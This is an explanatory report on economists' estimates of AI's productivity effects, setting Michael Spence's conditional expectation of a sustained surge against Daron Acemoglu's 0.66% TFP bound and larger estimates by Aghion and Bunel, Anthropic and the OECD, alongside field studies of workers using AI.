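# Michael Spence's expectation of AI productivity gains and the estimates of skeptical economists

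## What Spence expects from AI, and the conditions he sets

Michael Spence, a former dean of Stanford's business school, shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other. He advises Google and major investment firms, as the journalist Vikram Khanna reported in *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026).

Since 2023 Spence has argued that artificial intelligence could bring a large and lasting rise in productivity growth, provided that it spreads through the whole economy. Some economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The two claims are hard to compare because Spence gives no growth figure, Acemoglu lists things his estimate leaves out, and they have different measures of productivity in mind.

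### Two kinds of productivity, and levels versus growth

Labor productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it excludes gains that come only from having more machinery. If a delivery company buys more vans, for example, it may carry more parcels per driver, which raises its labor productivity but may not raise its TFP. The distinction matters for AI because chips and data centers are capital, so an investment boom can lift labor productivity for a while even if nobody finds a better way to work.

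A one-time rise in productivity is also different from a lasting rise in its growth rate. An example is an economy that produces $100 per hour of work and whose productivity grows by 1% a year. If AI makes it 5% more productive once, with the gain arriving gradually over ten years, growth runs at about 1.5% during that decade and then returns to 1%. Productivity reaches $116 after ten years instead of $110. If AI instead raises growth to 1.5% permanently, productivity also reaches $116 after ten years, so the two cases look the same in the statistics. After thirty years, productivity is about $142 in the first case and $156 in the second, and the gap keeps widening. Spence expects a "sustained surge", which is closer to the second case, though he has not said how many years he means.

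### The argument from supply

Spence first made the case at length in 2023 in *The Coming AI Economic Revolution*, a *Foreign Affairs* article written with James Manyika of Google. The article began with a diagnosis of the world economy, which Spence (2024) repeated and extended in *AI's Promise for the Global Economy*, for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). For about three decades, China and other emerging economies had added huge amounts of productive capacity, which held prices down and let central banks keep interest rates low. That source of cheap supply is running out. Economies that produce more than 75% of world output have aging populations, and many are short of workers. Companies now pay extra to spread their suppliers across several countries; Apple, for instance, had moved enough production to India to make 15% of its iPhones there. Governments carry heavy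 debts, 120% of GDP in the United States, and must pay higher interest on them. Productivity growth had also been weak since the 2008 financial crisis.

Azenui, Hlatshwayo and Spence (2025) argue in *Economic Tectonics*, an IMF working paper on the American economy, that weak productivity growth matters more now than it did in 2012. After the financial crisis, households were repairing their finances and spending little, so weak demand limited output more than low productivity growth did. Productivity growth became the limit once spending recovered after the pandemic. If they are right, a productivity gain is worth more today than it would have been then, because it allows output to grow without pushing up inflation. Spence adds that it could in time lower real interest rates and make the energy transition easier to pay for.

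Spence thinks a sustained surge in productivity is possible because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in most sectors, like electricity or computing. He argues that only such technologies can raise productivity across a whole economy, since a tool that serves one industry can raise only that industry's output.

Those premises show only that an economy-wide surge is possible. A technology needs uses everywhere to produce one, but having them does not guarantee it. Computing also had uses nearly everywhere, yet American productivity growth slumped in the decade when smartphones became universal. Manyika and Spence replied that earlier software could take over only work that someone could write down as exact steps, such as bookkeeping and filing, and had little effect on medicine, law or consulting. Machine learning works by recognizing patterns, so it can help with tasks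 that nobody knows how to codify, and people can direct a language model in ordinary speech. The reply accounts for the limited range of the older technology, but it is a weaker answer to the other problem, that many large sectors hardly adopted the technology even where it was useful.

Spence relies on other people's estimates of how much AI could add to output, mainly those of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. In June 2023 it estimated that generative AI could add more than $4 trillion a year to the world economy, on top of $11 trillion from other AI and automation. Manyika and Spence compared the $4 trillion to the size of the German economy. World output was then roughly $100 trillion, so $4 trillion would raise it by about 4%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth during the decade and nothing afterward.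 McKinsey was estimating potential gains, and Manyika and Spence expected actual gains to fall short of such projections in the near term.

They also cited research on jobs. By some estimates, about a tenth of occupations would decline because machines could do nearly all their tasks, while about two-thirds would change, with AI assisting in a third of their tasks on average. Multiplying the last two fractions suggests that AI would assist with a little over a fifth of all tasks, though this figure is rough because occupations differ in size. Their workplace evidence was a study of customer-service agents, whose productivity rose 14% with an AI assistant.

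### What the American figures measure

Spence thinks AI might reverse the slowdown in US productivity growth. He puts average growth at 1.68% a year from 1998 to 2007 and 0.38% from 2010 to 2019, but does not say which measure of productivity he is using.

The measure is almost certainly labor productivity, defined as real value added (sales minus purchased inputs, corrected for inflation) per full-time-equivalent worker. Azenui and colleagues use that measure for the same two periods and likewise divide the economy into tradable sectors, whose products can be sold across borders, and nontradable ones, such as health care and construction. Spence and Azenui (2023) had already used value added per employee from the same official source in *America's widening productivity gap*. This match is inferred, since neither 1.68 nor 0.38 appears in the text of the working paper.

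The choice of measure makes a large difference. Simple averages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly figures for output per hour are well above Spence's numbers in both periods.

| Source | Coverage | Before the financial crisis | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence | Whole economy | 1.68% (1998–2007) | 0.38% (2010–2019) |
| Spence | Tradable sectors | 4.27% | 1.23% |
| Spence | Nontradable services | 0.73% | about zero |
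| Manyika and Spence | Labor productivity | 1.73% (decade before the crisis) | 0.53% (decade before the pandemic) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Output per hour | 2.9% (1998–2007) | 1.1% (2010–2018) |

The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) also gives 1.1% a year for the business sector in 2010–2019. Part of the gap probably comes from government, which Spence's figures include. Statisticians value public services at what they cost, so measured productivity there hardly changes. Spence and Azenui put its growth at 0.25% a year and warned against reading much into that figure. The starting year may also matter, because output per hour jumped 3.4% in 2010 as the economy recovered. Without that year, the Bureau's average drops to 0.8%.

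Growth fell by more than half on every one of these measures, so the slowdown is not in doubt, but the measures give different baselines. Adding an AI effect to 0.38% gives a lower total than adding the same effect to 1.1%. A full recovery from 0.38% to 1.68% would require annual growth to rise by about 1.3 percentage points. Spence does not make that calculation or promise that AI will deliver that increase.

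### Why so much depends on diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across sectors and across firms of all sizes. Spence returns to it in almost everything he has written on AI, and the method that Azenui and colleagues use to take productivity growth apart helps to explain why. In simplified form,

g = Σ sᵢ (eᵢ + lᵢ + pᵢ)

where g is growth in the whole economy's labor productivity and sᵢ is the share of sector i in total value added. The terms in brackets are growth in the sector's own productivity (eᵢ), growth in its share of employment (lᵢ) and growth in the price of its output relative to other prices (pᵢ).

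In 2023 the nontradable sectors accounted for 77% of American jobs and 68% of real value added, so even a large gain confined to tradable sectors such as software, finance and advanced manufacturing can have a modest effect on national productivity. If AI added one percentage point to yearly productivity growth in the tradable sectors and nothing elsewhere, the national rate would rise by only about a third of a point. For the tradable sectors alone to produce the whole 1.3 points, their productivity would have to grow by more than 5% a year, faster than it did during the internet boom.

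Shifts in employment between industries can lower productivity growth. Spence and Azenui calculated that a hospitality worker produced $41,355 of value added in 2021, against a national average of $130,000. When workers leave a highly productive industry for a hotel or restaurant, average productivity falls even if no industry has become less productive. Azenui and colleagues found that such shifts reduced American productivity growth over 1998–2023 as a whole. AI that displaces people from the most productive sectors could therefore offset some of the gains it produces.

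### The conditions, from 2023 to 2026

Manyika and Spence doubted from the start that market forces alone would raise productivity sharply across the economy. They thought a large and long surge almost certain if businesses throughout the economy used AI applications effectively. That condition is demanding, because firms would have to reorganize how they work, and small firms might lack the money to experiment. The gains also had to come mainly from producing more, since making the same amount with fewer people would leave the shortage of supply in place.

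A year later, Spence said that meaningful effects on labor productivity might start to appear by the end of the decade, though he called this "just a guess" based on current patterns of investment. He cited Amara's law, a Silicon Valley maxim that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He had little doubt about technology and finance, but he worried about government, health care, construction and hospitality, which employ many people and tend to adopt new technology late. Based on studies of earlier digital technology, he thought these sectors might well fall further behind if governments left adoption to the market.

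The same article recommends that developers and firms favor augmentation, which makes a person better at a task, over automation, which replaces the person. Spence borrows an example from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. An experienced doctor may have treated thousands of patients, but a medical AI can learn from the records of hundreds of thousands, so it can help her and help a beginner even more.

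A productivity surge may not require augmentation, because output per worker can rise whether AI assists workers or replaces them. In *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?*, a July column, Spence (2025) ties augmentation mostly to who benefits. He counts himself among those who "anticipate significant AI-enabled productivity gains" but asks whether incomes will rise broadly. Cheaper production lowers prices. Where demand is elastic, sales grow enough that the industry keeps or adds workers; where a 10% price cut raises sales by less than 10%, the industry cuts jobs. In the last wave of digital automation, many displaced workers ended up in less productive and worse-paid jobs. Such moves are the one way that too much automation would also hold back productivity. He concludes that economy-wide gains require AI to reach nontradable sectors and lower- and middle-income jobs.

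His most guarded statement came a month later in the working paper, where Azenui and colleagues wrote that the expected boom "may not come to pass" or might be much smaller. They still saw a reasonable chance that new technologies, including AI, would produce a surge by the end of the decade, and they called adoption in the big nontradable employers the critical question. In another column that year, Spence (2025) argued for active, sector-by-sector policy. He predicted "subpar economic growth" without it and described a "two-speed pattern of diffusion" as the likely result.

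*Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on how AI is redefining the global economy* (2025) is an interview published in October by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university. Spence said that, historically, major technologies affect isolated companies and sectors fairly quickly, but the big effects take many years because people must change their habits and one invention leads to others that firms then have to evaluate. He expected AI's largest effects only after it had reached every sector and every size of firm. At a Hong Kong conference in November, he said that whether AI raises productivity broadly or deepens inequality is a choice and cannot be forecast, according to the summary in the Asia Global Institute's *AsiaGlobal Dialogue* (2025).

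At a forum in Chengdu in May 2026, Spence said that AI could make labor productivity surge, but that how strongly was still an open question. He praised China's five-year plan for pushing AI into ordinary industries and saw no similarly deliberate effort in the United States, according to the transcript in EqualOcean's *Survival Rules for Turbulent Times* (2026). At a dinner in Singapore three days later, he guaranteed that with a slow rollout "you will not see the productivity surge", and certainly not at the speed people hope for, as Kwan Wei Kevin Tan reports in *AI's impact on jobs won't be clear-cut, says Nobel laureate Michael Spence*.

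Those remarks seem at odds with Spence's reputation as an optimist. His view of what AI could do has hardly changed since 2023, but his condition and his description of American policy together suggest that the US surge will be late or partial unless something changes.

In Singapore he also said that "almost for sure there's overinvestment" in AI by American technology companies, even though he advises Google and investment firms. Each company would rather spend too much than risk coming third. Overinvestment is compatible with a productivity surge, because companies can fail to earn back what they spend on a technology that makes its users much more productive. Spence made roughly this point to Khanna in an interview published in June, where he saw "a little bit" of a bubble and recalled that Amazon and Google came out of the internet bubble. He again expected businesses to adopt AI more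 slowly than enthusiasts think, and he predicted that official statistics would miss much of the benefit.

In these articles, papers and interviews, Spence gives no growth figure of his own for AI and does not respond to Acemoglu's calculation. The bibliography of the 2025 working paper lists two older papers by Acemoglu, neither about AI. The program for Luohan Academy's *Frontier Dialogue #16* (2025), an online event held on November 5 by the Hangzhou research institute, lists Spence's concluding remarks directly after a talk in which the economist Carol Corrado contrasted Acemoglu's cautious outlook with more optimistic ones. The academy posted a video of Spence's remarks, but a search found no transcript, so it remains unclear whether he discussed Acemoglu's outlook.

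Spence and Acemoglu agree on a good deal of policy. In July 2026 both signed a call to prepare for an economic transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action on AI's economic* (2026). In the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Acemoglu said there was an urgent need to redirect AI to benefit workers. Spence called for an effort to steer it in beneficial directions and stressed the "high level of uncertainty about the magnitude and timing of the impacts".

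## Acemoglu's calculation and the larger estimates that dispute it

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) divided the American economy into work tasks, estimated the share AI would affect within about ten years, and multiplied that share by the average saving. This gave a ceiling of 0.66% on TFP growth over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu could simply multiply because of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, TFP in the whole economy rises by roughly the cost saving times that activity's share of GDP. If trucking makes up 2% of GDP and a better engine cuts its costs by 10%, national TFP rises by about 0.2%. Even a large saving in a small part of the economy therefore adds little to the total. The theorem applies to small changes in a competitive economy.

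### How the calculation reaches 0.66%

Acemoglu needed four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share × share that pays × labor saving × labor's share of costs

0.0066 ≈ 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535

The 20% is the share of exposed tasks, those that AI could perform or substantially help with. It comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 task descriptions from American occupations. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half the activities in it, and weighted each occupation by its total wages. The research on jobs that Manyika and Spence cited implies a similar share.

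Using AI does not save money in every exposed task, because the system may cost more than the labor it replaces. Acemoglu assumed that it would in 23% of them, a figure he took from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. He applied the figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He conceded that this was "not an innocuous step" but had no other source. Multiplying the exposed 20% of the economy by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

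The 27% is the average time saving in two studies, one of writing tasks (40%) and one of customer-service agents (14%). Acemoglu treated time saved as labor cost saved. Since labor makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed work, a 27% cut in labor costs lowers total costs by 14.4%. A 14.4% saving on 4.6% of the economy gives 0.66%.

Moderate changes to these inputs have little effect on the result. Including an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster would raise Acemoglu's result to 0.89%. If rapidly falling costs made AI worthwhile in 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, the result would also be about 0.9%.

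Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high, because the experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as in transcribing a recording or keeping service records. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client, lack both. He classified about 27% of the exposed work as hard and assumed that AI would save 7% of labor costs there, half the saving in customer service. This assumption lowers the estimated gain to 0.53%. He makes clear that the 7% is a guess, since hardly anyone had yet used AI for such work.

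The effect on GDP is larger than on TFP because firms invest more when productivity rises. If the capital stock grows in proportion, GDP rises by about 1.75 times as much as TFP, which gives 0.93–1.16% over ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, GDP rises by 1.4–1.56%. Acemoglu adds that this extra investment comes out of consumption, so it does not make people better off by the same amount.

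Acemoglu's April 2024 draft gave slightly different figures, 0.71% (as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024) and 0.55% with hard tasks included. A revised labor share would explain the drop from 0.71% to 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, worked from the draft and attribute a labor share of 0.57 to Acemoglu, and putting 0.57 into the formula yields 0.71%. Lichtenberg's June 2026 *Fortune* profile, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, still gives the draft's figure of "roughly 0.55%".

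### What the upper bound covers

Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound, but it covers only savings in tasks that people already do. He left out AI's effect on scientific research because he thought large advances there were unlikely to matter within ten years. He also left out improvements in work that machines already do, such as automated inventory control.

The largest omission is new tasks, meaning products and kinds of work that did not exist before. Acemoglu accepts that they could add more to productivity than all the cost savings together. In his framework, new tasks also include gains from reorganizing a business around AI, which Manyika and Spence said firms would have to do. The 0.66% therefore excludes, by design, part of the gain Spence expects.

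Acemoglu leaves new tasks out because he doubts that AI developers are working toward them. He also said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* that nobody yet knows where they will come from. Some may also be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertising. In a calculation he calls very speculative, based on a study of social media, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

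Acemoglu's estimate could also be too high, because he made no deduction for slow adoption or for the time firms need to reorganize. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small and medium-sized firms, which tend to adopt slowly, do much of the work exposed to AI. Firms must also pay to reorganize before they benefit, a delay known as the productivity J-curve. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that the flat part of the curve can last 20 years for digital technology.

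### The main objections

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones, especially its effect on research. If AI speeds up research, every other technology improves faster, and even a modest increase in that rate could outweigh any savings on office work. Acemoglu's answer is that his estimate covers only ten years.

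His forecast about research has held up poorly for discovery. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in capabilities is already under way and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But his forecast about output may still hold. Aghion and Bunel point out that an AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone must then test them in a laboratory. Moll and Imas also expect "long and variable lags" before new capabilities show up in GDP.

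Aghion and Bunel criticize the 23% figure. They read it as the share of computer-vision tasks in which AI is cost-effective at current prices, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Computing costs have fallen by about 22% a year. If that pace continues, Svanberg and colleagues project that the share will rise to around 50% within ten years. Acemoglu answers that firms must also pay for data and programmers, and he regards even a 10% yearly decline in total cost as aggressive. His point about computing is fair, but it supports a figure between 23% and 50%, not the assumption that costs stay constant.

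Another possible objection is that the formula has no term for workers whom AI frees to move to more useful jobs. Acemoglu thinks such moves add very little. In a competitive economy, firms keep hiring until the last worker adds about as much value in each activity, so moving a few people changes almost nothing. This reasoning is weaker when markets are far from competitive or when the change is large.

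A newer model helps test the second of those worries. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built three scenarios for the years to 2030. Even in the most extreme one, simple multiplication slightly overstates the TFP gain over six years, giving 14.4% compared with the paper's published 13.4%, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the numbers that economists put into the formula.

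### The larger estimates

Acemoglu wrote partly in response to two forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which would leave productivity about 16% higher. McKinsey estimated the combined effect of AI and other automation at 1.5–3.4 percentage points of yearly GDP growth in advanced economies. McKinsey's range is not directly comparable to Acemoglu's figure because it covers more technologies and because GDP growth includes the effect of added investment.

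Aghion and Bunel allow a more direct comparison because they kept Acemoglu's formula and changed the inputs. Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. The table compares Aghion and Bunel's inputs with Acemoglu's and those of Korinek and colleagues, using the MIT Stone Center's annual figures.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Share where AI pays or firms use it | Saving | Labor share | TFP gain, points a year |
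|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 0.60 | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so 0.45 means a cost cut of about 36%. Their annual gains cover six years, while the other two estimates cover ten.

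Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's. The largest part of the difference comes from tripling the share of tasks exposed to AI, followed by the share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable (2.2 times as high) and the labor saving (1.5 times). The 60% exposed share is also their least certain input. It comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires, and AI can have some of those abilities without being able to do most of the job's tasks. The 40% labor saving includes the programming experiment that Acemoglu excluded as too narrow. Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points, and Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

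Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Electricity raised yearly labor productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and computing raised it by 0.8 points in the United States from 1996 to 2007. Both boosts ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from automating existing tasks to end too, once the whole economy has adopted AI. They think only faster production of new ideas could raise growth permanently. If they are right, a "sustained" surge of the kind Spence expects depends heavily on AI in research.

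In 2024 Aghion and Bunel called that permanent effect "difficult to quantify", but Aghion has since estimated it. At a Barcelona event in June 2026 he said AI's contribution to innovation would keep adding 0.3 points a year beyond the first decade, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026). In Shanghai that September he repeated the estimate of 0.68 points a year from automating tasks and added at least 0.4 from new ideas, for a total of about 1.08, according to Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026). He warned that a few dominant companies could hold back the gains.

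In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate, from 100,000 user conversations, how long each task would have taken without help. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic then applied Hulten's theorem, assumed that the whole economy would adopt such systems within ten years, and calculated that they would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and about 1.1 points to annual TFP growth.

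Anthropic's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's mainly because it uses a larger saving per task. Cutting a task's time by 80% makes a worker five times as fast, and the logarithm of five, about 1.6, enters the formula where Acemoglu used 0.27. Anthropic's result implies that the tasks in its sample account for about 11% of American wages, less than the 20% Acemoglu counted as exposed but more than the 4.6% he kept in his calculation. The 80% figure is hard to accept at face value, partly because Anthropic sells Claude. The figure also leaves out the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's work outside the conversation, and earlier controlled trials mostly found savings between 14% and 56%.

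Anthropic lowered the estimate in January 2026 after measuring how often Claude fails. On requests sent through Anthropic's developer interface, Claude completed about 60% of tasks of under an hour and 45% of tasks of over five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. After allowing for failures and for slow steps that hold up the rest of a job, Anthropic reduced the estimated gain to 0.7–1.2 percentage points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026).

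Estimates based on models of individual industries fall in the middle. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, accounts for likely adoption rates and trade between industries, and estimates that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points to yearly TFP growth, or 0.4–0.9 points to labor productivity growth. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) model 65 American industries and project TFP gains of up to 0.9 points. They expect the smallest gains where work is mostly manual, which fits Spence's concern about construction and hospitality.

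Some technologists go much further and predict economic growth of 10% a year or more. Moll and Imas, who call themselves extremely bullish on AI, think such growth is extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4–5%, which is still about twice the usual American rate.

### What Spence's surge would require

Spence has made no numerical forecast. As an illustration, if AI fully reversed the slowdown he describes, raising yearly productivity growth from 0.38% back to 1.68%, productivity after ten years would be about 14% higher than at the slower rate.

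In Acemoglu's formula, faster diffusion can raise only the share of exposed tasks in which firms use AI. If that share went from 23% to 100%, including tasks where AI costs more than it saves, the gain would be 20% times 14.4%, or 2.9%. To close the gap, AI would also have to affect more of the economy or save more on each task. If it affected half of the economy and cut total costs there by 27%, the gain would be 13.5%. That cut would mean saving about half of all labor costs in the affected work.

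This overstates what Spence's expectation requires, however, because his growth rates almost certainly measure labor productivity, while Acemoglu's formula gives TFP. By Acemoglu's conversion, output per worker rises about 1.75 times as much as TFP. Complete diffusion would then raise output per worker by about 5%, still far short of 14%. But a 14% rise in output per worker requires a TFP gain of only about 8%. If AI affected half of the economy, Acemoglu's original saving of 14.4% would produce a TFP gain of 7.2%, which is nearly enough. Aghion and Bunel's estimate, converted in the same way, is a rise of about 12% in output per worker.

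By this formula, productivity growth could therefore return to its earlier pace without very large savings on each task if AI can do useful work in about half of the economy. Acemoglu's figure of 20% is too low for that. It is based on GPT-4's ratings of which tasks could be done by AI and the software that people might build on it. Whether later models have widened the range of exposed tasks therefore matters more to this dispute than how quickly firms adopt existing tools.

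### Acemoglu in 2026

In the June interview with Lichtenberg, Acemoglu kept to a modest figure. He estimated that firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, which he equated with a 1–1.5% rise in GDP. He said automation raises productivity much only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, and the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out a small advantage. For truly huge gains, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at nearly everything). He doubts that AGI is close, because current models perform badly in too many parts of real work. By the arithmetic above, a return to pre-crisis growth would not require truly huge gains.

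In posts that Gans (2026) collected in October in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities" and agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". But he suspects that the methods AI companies use to reach those capabilities produce a "distorted intelligence" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

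## Experiments and studies of workers who use AI

Manyika and Spence cited *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) as evidence of what AI could do, and Acemoglu drew on it for his estimate of a 27% labor saving. The study followed 5,179 customer-service agents at a large company that sells business software. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved 14% more customer problems per hour on average, and novices resolved 34% more. In the version published in 2025, which covers 5,172 agents, the average gain is 15%, and less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30%.

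The assistant used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. It suggested replies during each chat, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. Only two people trained agents to use it, and the company had a limited budget, so members of the same team got access at different times, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not have it yet. Agents who got access were already somewhat more productive than those who never did, so adjusting for differences between agents lowers the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. That is about 0.3 more problems solved an hour, on top of 2.

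Customers were about as satisfied as before, and the share of problems resolved hardly changed. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster with the assistant, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

### Why a 14% gain fits both views

A 14% gain is large for one company, but its effect on the whole economy depends on how much work it reaches. In Acemoglu's formula, a 14% labor saving cuts total costs by about 7.5%. TFP would rise by less than 0.08% if that happened in work accounting for 1% of the economy, and by 7.5% if it happened in all work. Acemoglu expects savings in 4.6% of the economy within ten years, while Spence asks what would happen if AI reached every sector. They can both accept the study and still disagree about how much other work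 would see gains like those in customer service.

Many jobs probably don't resemble contact-center work. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact-center agents leave each year, so the centers always have many beginners, who gain most from the AI assistant. An accounting firm whose staff stay for ten years has less to gain from software that mainly speeds up learning. Few occupations also keep records like those of chat support, which show every problem and how it ended. The developers trained the assistant on these records, giving extra weight to chats by top performers.

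### The early experiments on writing and coding

The other study Acemoglu used was a 2023 online experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which people with access to ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks about 40% faster. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 56% less time.

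These experiments showed that AI could greatly speed up some tasks, which was not obvious at the time. But the participants worked on short, self-contained assignments that someone else had chosen, while real jobs also involve deciding what to do, finding out what a client wants and fixing old work. The programming task was unusually favorable to AI because the programmers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

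Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' answers on some tasks but could make them worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Such experiments cannot show whether an employer ends up producing more, because the participants' work is not part of any firm's output.

### Trials with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI on ordinary work. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with the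 models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists who forecast the result expected a 39% cut.

The trial covered only experts working in code they knew well, on projects with strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is useless in other settings. The gap between the time the developers believed they saved and the measured result matters beyond this trial, because many estimates of AI's benefits rest on workers' own reports of time saved.

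In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish a speedup.

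METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that the trial understates the effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others declined to take part at all, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may explain some of those refusals. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

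### Pay and hours in Denmark

Official records of earnings and hours avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they don't directly measure productivity. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked such records to a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

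Humlum and Vestergaard found that the average effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. They found the same among daily users and at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupations, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few people switched to change the average.

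Productivity could have risen even though pay did not. Employers might have kept the gain as profit or passed it on to customers through lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether this happened because their data on company revenue end in 2022. Among workers whose employers encouraged AI, bought a chatbot and offered training, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. AI also created new tasks, 35% of which involved checking quality or enforcing rules on its use. Many teachers now have to detect homework that students used AI to produce, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of the technology.

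The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, used the same sample and reached a similar conclusion. The March 2026 update uses employment records that end in December 2024. It is therefore good evidence about the first two years of chatbots, but it provides no evidence about the agents that came into wide use afterward.

### Field studies from 2026

A field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba had more mixed results than the American study. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. It also disrupted the work of the top performers. Customers may value a better conversation, but a company can handle more cases with the same staff only if the agents also get through them faster.

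Evidence on AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, comes mostly from companies that build them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new tools. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

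This is the most favorable evidence from a real workplace, but Anthropic is unusual because it sells the agents and has reorganized its work around them to a degree few companies have. It also did not assign the tools at random, so employees may have adopted them just when they were becoming more productive for other reasons. The amount of code is a poor measure of output because AI can write longer programs that do the same thing. Sales per representative is a better measure, but it can also rise because more customers want the product.

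Wilmers and colleagues also found that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded to this new constraint by building tools to monitor the agents, which was itself new work.

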